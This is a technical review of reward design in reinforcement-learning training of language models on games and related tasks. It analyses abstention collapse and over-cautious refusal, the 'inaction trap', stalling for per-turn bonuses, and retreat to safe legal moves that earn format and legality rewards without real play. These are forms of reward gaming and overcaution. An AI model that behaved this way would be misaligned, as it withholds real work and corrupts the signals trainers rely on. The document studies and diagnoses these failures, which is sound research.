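When a system gives medical advice or edits a database, a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, so abstaining is valuable if the model does it on the right questions. The puzzle model in Reinforced Hesitation mostly did. When it answered, it was right 84% of the time without a penalty, 95% with a penalty of λ = 1, and more than 99% with λ = 10.

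The surrounding software can also use a refusal as a signal to try again. Mohamadi and colleagues resampled the λ = 1 model up to 64 times until it gave an answer, which raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% but also raised errors to about 7%. In another test, they asked the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. This solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries.

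The same approach could work in chess if the program running the game treated "I don't know" as a request for another sample. But the trainer would have to limit the number of requests, or the model could abstain forever.

### Resigning and passing

Resignation is abstention that the rules allow, and an illegal-move penalty can make it too attractive. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss or resignation −1 and an illegal move −P. If the model plays on, it wins with probability w, makes an illegal move with probability q and otherwise loses. Playing on is then worth

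w − (1 − w − q) − qP = 2w − 1 − q(P − 1)

so it beats resigning only if

w > q(P − 1)/2

Suppose 20% of games end in an illegal move (q = 20%), which takes an error rate of only about 0.6% per move over 40 moves. With P = 2, the model should play on if its chance of winning is above 10%. With P = 10, the chance would have to be above 90%, but the model can win at most 80% of games, so the best policy would be to resign on the first move.

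The ordering condition requires P to be greater than 1, so the model always has some reason to resign a hopeless game. Scoring resignation the same as an illegal move removes that reason. A trainer who only wants to save time on lost games can have an engine end them and score them as losses.

Models do resign when they have the option. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models on Chinese chess from 119 positions with a forced win. The models could enter a command to resign, which counted as a loss. In failed games where they could see the board, 9.3% of commands in the last quarter of play were resignations. Earlier mistakes may already have cost them the win, so this doesn't show that they gave up too early. The models were also tested only after training, so the results can't show whether a penalty taught them to resign.

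Chai and colleagues also ran a version that hid the board after the first turn. The share of games lost through invalid actions or missing commands rose from 2.7% to 27.6%. But the prompt for that version wrongly described the board as the standard opening position, and 70.5% of the rejected first-turn moves would have been legal from that position. A sudden rise in apparent refusals can therefore come from a faulty prompt.

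Passing is a legal move in games such as Go, so the result of the game should determine the value of a pass, with no separate score for abstaining.

### How to recognise a collapse

The average reward can rise while a model stops answering. With λ = 10, a model that answers everything and is right 60% of the time averages −3.4, so refusing everything, which scores 0, looks like a large improvement. If the average reward climbs to 0 and stays there, the model may have stopped answering.

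The most direct measure is the share of rollouts that attempt an answer, split by difficulty. In the λ = 10 puzzle run, abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95% throughout, so the spike in abstention and the recovery were visible only on easy puzzles. The trainer should count malformed and truncated outputs separately, because the model can produce them instead of openly refusing. In games, the trainer should also log resignations separately from losses on the board.

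A trainer can set aside questions that the starting model solved every time. If the model later abstains on these, it has become too cautious. The trainer can then remove the option to abstain to see whether the model can still solve them, as Che and colleagues did.

A spike in abstention isn't always a reason to stop the run. The model can still learn if it attempts some easy problems. If every rollout in nearly every group abstains, the run has little chance of recovering soon.

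### Preventing and repairing it

If the game requires a move, the simplest remedy is to leave abstention out of the prompt and score refusals and malformed outputs no higher than illegal moves. Bottman and Oblomkov do part of this in mathematics, where they penalize an unreadable answer as much as a wrong one.

Where abstention is allowed, the penalty should start below p/(1 − p), where p is the model's current accuracy, and rise only as the model improves. This limit is 2.3 at 70% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of schedule on their logic task, though not on abstention, by starting with a generous reward and making it stricter later. In three runs, the model kept giving the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant test questions. Models trained under the strict reward from the start fell to 4–15%, then recovered to 20–47%.

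A warm-up can teach the format before the penalty for wrong answers begins. Before their competition mathematics runs, Mohamadi and colleagues trained the model for 20 updates with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a format error. None of these runs collapsed, but they had no comparison run without the warm-up. *KARL* (2026) similarly separates learning to answer from learning when to abstain.

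A trainer can also adjust the reward for abstaining. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, attempting a question is better than abstaining only when the chance of success is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) ties the abstention reward to p̂, the success rate among the rollouts that attempt an answer. The reward is 1 when all attempts fail and 0 when half succeed, which fits the formula 1 − 2p̂. If that is the formula, the threshold is still 50%, because an attempt is worth 2p̂ − 1, but refusing an easy question now earns a negative reward. The method needs some attempts in each group to estimate p̂, so it would need another way to estimate it if the model abstained in every rollout.

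Arora and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. In practice, each success receives (1 − c) divided by the number of successes in the group, and each rollout without an error receives c divided by the number of such rollouts. The table shows this for an invented group of eight maze attempts with c = 0.4. Both sets of advantages subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and the calculation leaves out a small smoothing constant.

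| Outcome | Ordinary reward | Advantage | GracefulRL weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal (1) | 1 | +0.73 | 0.70 | +0.58 |
| Goes to the safe square (3) | 0.4 | +0.13 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Error (4) | 0 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.13 |

The ordinary reward reinforces the safe square, while GracefulRL slightly discourages it because one rollout reached the goal. If no rollout had succeeded, both would reinforce the safe square relative to an error. The drawback is that the model makes more errors than Chow's rule would allow. If attempts succeed 20% of the time and c = 0.4, the objective is highest when the model still attempts the task in 75% of rollouts.

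In the maze, GracefulRL succeeded more often and made fewer errors than the methods it was compared with. It also raised success and lowered errors when a language model played Minesweeper. On the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training altogether. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, for a score of

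α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the software discards answers whose confidence is too low. With a 1.5B model, the share of questions above the confidence limit rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added component estimated the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether written confidence would work as well.

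Arora et al. and Mohamadi et al. both found that training a model to abstain directly worked better than RLCR, a similar method based on confidence. But RLCR corresponds to a weight of α = 1, and Che et al. show that α should be greater than 1. At α = 1, a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to improve. Nobody has compared direct abstention with RLCR at a higher α.

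The confidence method is useful for chess because every rollout still contains a move, so the model keeps practising on difficult positions. When confidence is low, the program running the game could draw another sample.

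## When the model retreats to safe legal moves

A model can follow the rules of a game without making a real attempt to play it. In chess, it might copy the first move from the list in the prompt or shuffle a rook back and forth. In a text game, it might repeat "look" or "wait". Refusals usually produce invalid outputs, but these moves are readable and legal, so they earn the full format and legality rewards.

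### When a safe habit pays

Take the ChessArena weights of 0.1 for format, 0.3 for legality and 0.6 for a top move. Suppose a safe habit always produces a legal move, which happens to be a top move with probability s. Looking for the best move produces a top move with probability t and an illegal move with probability q. If every output is readable, the average rewards are

safe habit: 0.4 + 0.6s

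looking for the best move: 0.4 − 0.3q + 0.6t

so the safe habit earns more whenever

t − s < q/2

With q = 0.30, t = 0.22 and s = 0.10, looking for the best move earns 0.442, while the safe habit earns 0.460 despite finding fewer than half as many top moves. Looking for the best move raises the rate of top moves by 0.12, but the increase would have to exceed 0.15 to earn more than the safe habit.

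The safe habit's advantage can be temporary. If practice lowered q to 0.20 and nothing else changed, looking for the best move would earn 0.472, more than the safe habit. But a model that has already settled on the habit no longer produces the difficult moves it needs to practise. In this example, the habit's advantage of 0.018 is only about 6% of the standard deviation of a single output's reward, so the model would drift towards it slowly.

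Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is greater without a list of legal moves. Without one, their finished model would average at most 0.484 under these weights, slightly less than the 0.489 that a player choosing legal moves at random would average. With a list, the model would average 0.620, so it would lose reward by retreating to random legal moves.

In longer games, a bonus for each valid turn can pay for stalling. If each valid turn earns b, and solving the game earns S but ends it after n turns, stalling until a limit of T turns earns more when

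b(T − n) > S

With a bonus of 0.05, as in MARSHAL, and S = 1, stalling earns more reward if more than 20 turns would remain. That can't happen in tic-tac-toe, but it can in a text game with a limit of 50 turns.

Self-play can reward stalling even without a bonus. Suppose an illegal move scores −P for the player who makes it and 1 for the opponent, and each side has a probability q of ending the game with an illegal move. If the players are otherwise equal, playing on is worth −q(P − 1) on average. Shuffling pieces until the game is a draw is worth 0, which is better for any P above 1. The same policy plays both sides, so both can learn to shuffle, though either could still gain by attacking a passive opponent.

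### The inaction trap

Li and Shi use the term "inaction trap" for a policy that avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. They produced it by training Qwen3-30B to write mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. The model lost points when a proof step caused an error, but it got no reward for finishing a proof. Task success fell to about zero in all three runs. When they added credit for progress, still without rewarding finished proofs, only one run in three avoided this collapse.

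Combining a penalty with an outcome reward worked much better. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3-4B made 0.66 violations per episode with the combination and 3.71 with the outcome reward alone. It also took about 13 productive actions instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. Task success was low in both cases, at 9.7% and 12.2%. Li and Shi's full method also gives credit for following the rules and includes some demonstrations, which may explain part of the extra activity.

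They give four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalize specific bad actions that code can detect, never a lack of progress, because a model can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair the penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the model sometimes produces the correct action early in training, and choose a target it can't fake.

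An outcome reward alone may not keep a model from retreating to safe moves. In a simulated airline customer service task, Li and Shi added general rules, such as confirming before a call, that had little to do with success. The model soon stopped making risky calls, although the outcome reward was apparently still in place.

Applying Li and Shi's third rule to chess requires care. They reward particular useful steps, such as checking a precondition, whereas a legality reward credits any legal move, so a model can earn it by habitually playing safe ones.

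A format reward can also discourage a model from taking actions that risk a format error. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to answer questions about long videos, either immediately or after requesting more frames. When they added a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer, requests fell sharply early in training. A request could contain a format error and earn nothing, while even a random guess could reliably earn the format reward.

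Suppose a model that guesses without requesting frames is right 28% of the time, while one that requests frames makes a format error 20% of the time and is otherwise right 56% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and valid format earns f, guessing earns 0.28 + f on average and requesting earns 0.8 × (0.56 + f). With no format reward, requesting earns more, 0.448 against 0.28, but guessing earns more once f exceeds 0.84. He and colleagues removed the format reward because an invalid action already ended the attempt and forfeited the reward for a correct answer.

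Neither study is about games. A model writing a proof or answering a question can often stop early, but a model playing chess has to move every turn, so the closest it can come to doing nothing is to play a harmless move.

### What happens in games

Published cases from games are scarce, and none isolates a legality reward as the cause. The mechanism is therefore better supported than its frequency.

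The clearest case is in ALFWorld, where a model carries out household tasks through text commands. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a GiGPO-trained agent on 128 episodes. It completed 89.1% of them, and 98% of its actions were valid. But in the failed episodes, which ran to the limit of 50 steps, 72% of the observations repeated earlier ones.

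Almost all of this repetition must have come from valid actions. Fourteen failed episodes of 50 steps contain about 500 repeated observations, while the agent took only about 38 invalid actions in the whole test. The researchers didn't vary a legality reward, so the cause could still be poor planning.

The best candidate for this retreat in chess is the model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned on written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, most of its moves were legal but trivial, while their models with much more chess training made far fewer trivial moves. This fits the break-even formula, since a model that knows more chess finds more top moves when it looks for them and risks fewer illegal ones. But it also fits the simpler explanation that models that are worse at chess choose worse moves.

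Some models have such habits before any reinforcement learning. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested small models on a new strategy game in which a player can take several actions before ending the turn. Software limited the models to legal actions. Llama 3.1 8B won 5 of 50 games against a random player, and Ministral 3B won one. Llama averaged 0.9 actions before ending its turn and Ministral averaged 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player.

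A locally run Llama model chose the first option on the list in 66% of its decisions, compared with the 27% expected from uniform random choice. When Lucca shuffled the list, it still chose the first option 62% of the time. Its win rate was 18% with the shuffled list and 4% with the original order, but 50 games are too few to tell whether shuffling made a difference. Short turns don't fully explain the poor results either, because a Qwen model that acted about as often as the random player still didn't beat it.

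The preference for the first option varies by model. In a two-choice game in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in 78% of its immediate answers, Qwen3.8 27B in 59% and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to choose the second. If copying the first option earns a legality reward, training could strengthen an existing preference.

Models also repeat illegal moves, so repetition alone doesn't mean that a model is playing safe. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on a card game in which players combine numbers to make 24. The model ended up choosing "10" in different situations, often when that was invalid. Some repetition may begin with copying. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that when two small untrained Qwen models saw a record of their own illegal Sokoban move, they became more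 likely to repeat it, by factors of about 8 and 46.

### How to recognise a retreat

The total reward can rise during a retreat. In the break-even example, it goes from 0.442 to 0.460 while the share of top moves falls from 22% to 10%. A trainer should therefore plot legality and move quality separately, along with four measures of behaviour:

| Measure | During a retreat | Other possible cause |
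|---|---|---|
| Entropy of moves across positions | falls | the test positions are too similar |
| Share of actions with no effect | rises | the model misreads the state |
| Repeated positions | rise | the model is defending a draw |
| Game length | rises towards the limit | the model survives longer against a strong opponent |

Entropy measures how varied the choices are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of choice i. A model that uses four commands equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it writes "wait" 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. Low entropy within one position may only mean that the model has found the best move, so the trainer should measure it across many different positions.

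In chess, it also helps to measure the entropy of the chosen move's place on the list of legal moves. A model that always copies the first entry makes different moves in different positions, so the entropy of the moves themselves can stay high. Shuffling the list tests for this directly. If the chosen move changes with the order, the model is responding to the list more than to the board.

It also helps to measure repetition separately in lost or unfinished games. In the ALFWorld test, repeated observations averaged 16.7% over all episodes but 72% in the failed ones.

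### Step costs

A step cost subtracts a small amount c for every turn. If c is at least as large as the bonus b for each valid turn, the model has no incentive to prolong the game to collect the bonus. But a step cost can also make a quick loss score higher than a long draw. With c = 0.02, a draw worth 0 scores −1.2 after 60 turns, while a loss worth −1 scores −1.08 after four. To keep every draw above every loss in games of up to 200 turns, c has to stay below about 0.005.

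Studies outside games show that training can be sensitive to these penalties. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), a penalty weight of 0.1 on the number of searches made training more stable and answers more accurate, but a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy. A penalty for each step slowed learning in Li and Shi's file-handling tasks.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) reports a more severe failure on software tasks. Multiplying the correctness reward by 1 − 0.3 × (turns used / turns allowed) caused agents to stop after one turn. The factor cuts the reward by at most 30%, but when all attempts in a group are equally correct, normalisation can amplify the small differences in reward into a full-size signal to stop early.

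*InftyThink+* (2026) also multiplies the task reward by an efficiency factor, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. Even so, training on mathematics collapsed near the end when the factor fell linearly with each extra round of reasoning. Training was more stable with a curve that penalized the first few rounds only slightly.

### Limits on repetition

Dupty and colleagues subtract a penalty equal to 1/40 of the success reward each time an observation repeats within an episode. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every failed action, so the penalty applies to every failed action after the first. They compared only one PPO run with the penalty and one without it, each lasting 100 updates and otherwise identical. On familiar scenes, the penalty reduced repeated observations from 59% to 37% and raised the success rate from 39% to 58%.

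A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and 1/100 had no visible effect. Over a complete 50-step loop, the penalties would add up to about five times the reward for success at 1/10, 1.25 times at 1/40 and half of it at 1/100.

A similar penalty helped an older agent in *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019). The agent kept repeating failed commands, such as trying to go west without the machete it needed. With a deduction of 0.1 for repeated failures, such repeats made up 3.5% of training steps, and the agent learned much faster.

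These penalties seem to break Li and Shi's first rule, because they punish a lack of progress. They can still work in ALFWorld because the agent can't escape them by stopping. If a game allows resignation, the same penalties could encourage the model to resign. They can also punish useful repetition, such as returning to a room with a second object or repeating checks in chess to force a draw in a losing position.

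A hard limit is simpler. *Orak* (2025) ends its version of the number puzzle 2048 after five consecutive moves that leave the board unchanged. A model could evade this by changing the board on every fifth move. The rule would also miss a chess model that moves a rook back and forth, because each move changes the board, so chess training needs to count repeated positions. If the game ends at the limit, the ordering condition applies to the score the model receives for that game.

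Lowering the maximum number of turns would also shorten stalled games, but *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the gains from multi-turn training can shrink or reverse when agents have few turns.

Rewarding the model for being active is also risky. When He and colleagues gave a bonus for every type of action used, their model sometimes repeated one simple action in a loop. Giving the bonus only after a correct answer stopped this collapse. A bonus for each extra turn made training collapse even when it was given only after correct answers.

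### Shrinking the legality reward

With a legality weight w₂ and a top-move weight w₃, the safe habit wins when

t − s < q × w₂/w₃

In the example, if the trainer lowers w₂ from 0.3 to below 0.24, looking for the best move earns more reward than the safe habit. At 0.1, looking for the best move earns 0.302 and the safe habit earns 0.26. The trainer can make this change once the legal rate has stopped rising. Li and Shi similarly phase out their extra rewards and penalties after the model has learned to comply. In their file-handling tasks, keeping them at full strength led to overlong episodes and lower final success.

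The risk is that illegal moves return, because at a weight of 0 an illegal move scores the same as an ordinary legal one, which violates the ordering condition. A small positive weight avoids this. But in groups without a top move, GRPO's scaling gives a small weight the same effect as a large one, so training still favours safe moves. Verbalized Action Masking prunes moves the model has already tried, which can help in such groups by making the model choose something else.

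## When the model learns the format but not the game

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write readable, legal moves without teaching it to choose good ones. A model that settles on safe moves stops playing the better ones it sometimes found. A weaker model may hardly ever find a good move, in which case training improves only the format and legality of its moves, because nothing else earns it a reward.

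Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are readable and only 0.5% are both readable and correct. In a group of eight outputs, there is an 83% chance that some are readable and others aren't, but only a 4% chance that at least one is correct. At the start, about 20 times as many groups carry a signal about format as about play, so the model learns the format quickly. If 99.5% of its outputs are later readable but still only 0.5% are correct, all eight outputs will be readable and wrong in about 92% of groups. If the reward for the answer is 0 or 1, the model learns nothing from those groups.

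Increasing the format reward can't restart learning once every rollout earns it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that adding the same reward to every rollout leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

### A perfect format score over a flat task score

According to Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the typical sign of this failure is a format reward that climbs to 1.0 while accuracy stays at 0. The book's entry on it includes no data from a run, but it gives two possible causes. The model may have learned to write the tags but not to put anything useful inside them. Or the code that extracts answers may not recognise correct ones, for example because it expects plain text and the model writes in LaTeX. A chess parser that treats Qg7 and Qg7# as different moves could produce the same result.

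A trainer should first check the extraction code by reading a few dozen outputs. This takes minutes, and changing the size of the reward would not fix a faulty parser.

If the model has learned only the tags, Verma recommends giving the format reward only for correct answers and phasing it out once 95% of outputs have the right form. Neither step gives the model a correct answer to learn from. Phasing the reward out stops GRPO from reinforcing wrong answers just for their tags, but malformed outputs may then become more common again.

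The model needs some successes, and it can get them from easier positions, a list of legal moves, prior fine-tuning or a graded reward. But any extra reward has to track progress on the task. Verma trained a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software. When the only reward was for passing the tests, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within 30 updates. Later versions added stabilising terms and rewards for activity, such as the number of commands run. The last version stayed stable for 146 updates, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model fixed no more bugs than before.

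Verma concludes that the activity rewards taught the model to look busy. The reported numbers don't quite support this. A model that was learning to look busy should have earned more reward, but the average fell from about 0.196 at update 16 to 0.181 at the end, so the model seems to have stopped learning altogether.

Verma proposes on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model supplies a target for every token of the weaker model's own outputs, so the weaker model gets a training signal even when all its attempts fail. A trial on grade-school mathematics showed a gain of about one percentage point, too little to be statistically meaningful. For chess, the stronger model would also need to play well and divide text into the same tokens as the weaker one.

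### Three small models learn tic-tac-toe

The most detailed evidence from a game comes from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, by Aishik Nagar and Cheston Tan, which uses tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can compute the best moves in all of them. Nagar and Tan trained three small models with GRPO for up to 2,240 steps, using a reward that gave equal weight to format, legality and correctness. In some runs any legal move counted as correct, and in others only a best move did. The best-move runs started from the original model or from a checkpoint that had already learned to make legal moves.

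| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal move, untrained | 11.7% | 26.8% | 16.2% |
| Legal move, trained | 100% | 56.3% | 36.4% |
| Best move, untrained | 8.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Best move, trained from the original model | 71.6% | 34.6% | 10.4% |
| Best move, trained from the legal-move checkpoint | 75.6% | 42.1% | 27.3% |

Starting from the legal-move checkpoint helped all three models, Llama the most. Those runs also had more training in total, so the gain may come from the extra training rather than the order of the two stages.

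The untrained models found the best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, even though software forced their outputs into the required template, so missing tags don't explain their low scores. Nagar and Tan conclude that format alone doesn't explain the gains.

That holds for the tags, but the moves were also written in an unusual code. The numbers 1 to 9 stood for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's, so a model playing O made an illegal move if it answered 5 for the centre instead of 14. On unfinished boards, a random number from 1 to 18 would be a legal move about 20% of the time, which is close to the untrained models' rate. Some of what the models learned in training may therefore have been the code, which has more to do with format than strategy.

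Training made the biggest practical difference in full games, where an unreadable or illegal move lost the game immediately. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B forfeited 121 of its 160 games, while the trained version forfeited none of its 154. The trained model drew all 16 games against one of the faster, lighter commercial models. Against stronger ones it lost 84 games through legal play, although a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe. In completed games, 77% of its moves were optimal. At that rate, it would play four optimal moves in a row about 35% of the time.

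### How much of the gain is legality

A position in tic-tac-toe often has several equally good moves, so a player who knows only which squares are free can score well. Nagar and Tan calculated how often a random legal move would be a best move. The answer was 76.0% in unfinished positions with one or two legal moves and 39.2% in those with five or more. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 83.1% and 63.6%. To put these on a common scale, they used

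skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for random legal play and 1 for perfect play. The model's skill was 29.7% where it had little choice and 40.2% where it had a lot. It had therefore learned something about which legal moves are better.

The rise from 8.0% to 75.6% still greatly overstates how much the model learned about strategy. Finished games make up 17.5% of the positions, and there the model only has to identify that the game is over, which it did 97.8% of the time by the first checkpoint. Without them, its final accuracy would be about 71%. A player choosing random legal moves would score between 47% and 67% on the unfinished positions, assuming that the chance level for positions with three or four legal moves lies between the two published figures. Learning to make legal moves could therefore account for most of the rise.

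In positions with at least five legal moves, the two weaker models found a best move less often after training than random legal play, which found one 39.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B found one 33.3% of the time and Llama 32.3%. Many of their moves may have been illegal, which would explain the shortfall. Either way, their improvement over the untrained models isn't evidence that they learned to choose between legal moves.

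### Changed boards and unchanged features

Nagar and Tan also tested whether the models could handle the same positions in another notation. When they replaced the description in words with a board drawn in ASCII characters, the best Qwen2.5-1.5B model's score fell from 75.6% to 50.3%. Replacing X and O with random symbols lowered the score only to 70.1%. They see the larger drop as a sign that the model depends on the wording of the prompt and lacks a general understanding of the board.

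The model trained for legal moves also lost about a third on drawn boards, falling from 100% to 65.6%. So the main difficulty may have been finding the free squares in an unfamiliar drawing rather than choosing between them.

A score that doesn't change can also be a bad sign. Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on best moves from the original model, scored between 34.1% and 34.6% in all four combinations of board and symbols. This could mean that the model is robust to these changes, or that its answers hardly depend on the board. Llama's equivalent run stayed between 9.3% and 10.4%.

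Another test checked whether Qwen2.5-1.5B chose matching moves on tic-tac-toe boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. It did so on only about 57% of pairs. Even when each board had exactly one best move, so that a perfect player would always match, the model matched in 60–63% of cases. It scored 71.9% on entire families of equivalent boards kept out of training and 72.9% on families it had trained on, so it hadn't simply memorised positions.

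Nagar and Tan trained small classifiers, called probes, to read facts about the board from the models' internal activations. A probe scores 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.00 both before and after training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as having to block or having a forced win, scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. This score also stayed flat in the other two models. The stage of the game became much more prominent in the 1.5B model's middle layers, although the information was already there before training.

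Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more on information already explicit in the prompt and didn't create new strategic concepts. The probes alone can't establish this, because they read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its reasoning, and would miss anything it works out in the text. The written reasoning isn't conclusive either. In one example, the model writes that a board with six free squares has only one, yet still picks an optimal move.

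A further experiment shows that the model's moves do depend on the board. The researchers made 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board in each pair, they copied in activations from a late layer of its run on the other board. The model then played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board.

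The results suggest that Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the rules and some useful patterns of play, but the tests detected no general grasp of threats or symmetry. How much each part of the reward contributed is unknown, because there was no run without the format or legality reward.

### Paying only for format in mathematics

The effect of rewarding format alone is easier to isolate in mathematics. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several models with GRPO, comparing a reward of 1 for a correct answer with a reward of 1 for any answer in proper mathematical form, whether or not it was correct.

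With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two runs improved together for the first 15 updates, which produced about 85% of the model's total gain. After that, the format-only run barely improved through update 100. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the format-only run's gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

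| Model | Untrained | Format only | Correct answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| Llama3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

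The stall left the 7B Qwen model only 1.4 points lower by the end. The loss was much larger for Llama and Mathstral, so the 85% figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

On the MATH500 problem set, format-only training raised the 7B model's share of well-formed answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and its share of correct answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. If every correct answer was also well-formed, accuracy among well-formed answers rose only from 71% to 73%, so nearly all the improvement came from better formatting. With the reward for correct answers, accuracy among well-formed answers reached 78%.

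Rewarding format alone could help so much because the model already knew how to solve most of the problems. Given 64 attempts per problem, the untrained 7B model and the format-only model each solved 94.0% of MATH500. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, and they expect their approach to help less when the starting model is weak. Small models that know little chess, like those that levelled off on Hwang and colleagues' puzzles, have far fewer abilities to bring out, so a format reward would probably help them less and its gains would stop sooner.

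A stalled format-only run hasn't necessarily reached the model's limit. When Xin and colleagues added a reward for answers of moderate length, the 7B model reached 56.8%, higher than the run that rewarded correct answers.

### Reasoning that fits any board

A model can also learn to write reasoning that has little to do with the position. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAGEN, calls this template collapse. In Sokoban, for example, a model might write "I should move the box towards the target without getting it stuck" before any move on any board. It can vary the wording each time and always use the right tags.

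Trainers often monitor entropy to catch repetitive outputs, but entropy can miss template collapse. If X is everything the model has seen before a turn and Z is the reasoning it then writes, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning Z varies for a single input X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards 0.

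Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information from rollouts that the training run has already produced. One version works as follows:

1. Take the reasoning from one rollout.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds that text after each of the prompts in the batch.
3. Check whether the prompt that really produced it gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat this for every rollout and record the share of correct matches.

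If the reasoning ignores the input, the matches are correct only by chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts.

The researchers mostly trained Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks including Sokoban, Frozen Lake, Countdown and online shopping. Without countermeasures, the match rate fell well before the success rate did, while the reasoning for each input stayed varied. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Some runs kept nearly perfect format while their reasoning depended little on the input, so tracking format is not a way to detect template collapse.

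Wang and colleagues trace the problem to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. On these prompts, the task reward contributes little to the update, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which favours variety, contribute about equally on every prompt. When most groups of rollouts fail in the same way, training can therefore keep changing the model even though the model is no longer learning the game.

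To test this explanation, they ranked the Sokoban prompts at each update by how much their rewards varied and trained four models, each on a different quarter. The models trained on the two quarters with the most variation solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles. The other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%.

Their remedy is to leave prompts whose rewards vary little out of each update. This raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO but lowered the result on Frozen Lake by three points with GRPO. The filter works best when some prompts have much more varied rewards than others. A trainer can check this from a single batch by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where it hurt.

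Reasoning that depends on the input isn't necessarily good reasoning. A chess model that copied the FEN line into its reasoning section and then guessed would probably get a high match rate. A low value doesn't always mean worse play, either. In one Sokoban run, the researchers kept all the prompts but trained only on the best and worst rollouts for each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A falling match rate is a reason to read the outputs, but it isn't enough to conclude that a run has failed.

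### A checklist for judging a run

1. Plot the format, legality and task rewards separately. With the ChessArena weights, a model that goes from unreadable text to legal moves that are never top moves raises its average reward from 0 to 0.4. The total looks like steady progress, but the task curve stays at 0.
2. Measure move quality among legal moves only. If the model finds twice as many best moves just because twice as many of its moves are legal, this figure won't change. It can fall for a harmless reason, since a model that improves starts to make legal moves in harder positions too. To avoid this, compare two checkpoints only on positions where both gave a legal move.
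3. Compare the model with a random legal player. No simulation is needed: divide the number of best moves by the number of legal moves in each position and average the results. Leave out finished games and positions with only one legal move, and use the skill formula to compare positions with different amounts of choice.
4. Test the untrained model with the correct format forced, including any special code for the moves. Then test it again with its choice restricted to legal moves. The gap between the second result and the trained model's quality among legal moves is a better estimate of what training taught it about play, although the restriction can distort which move the untrained model chooses.
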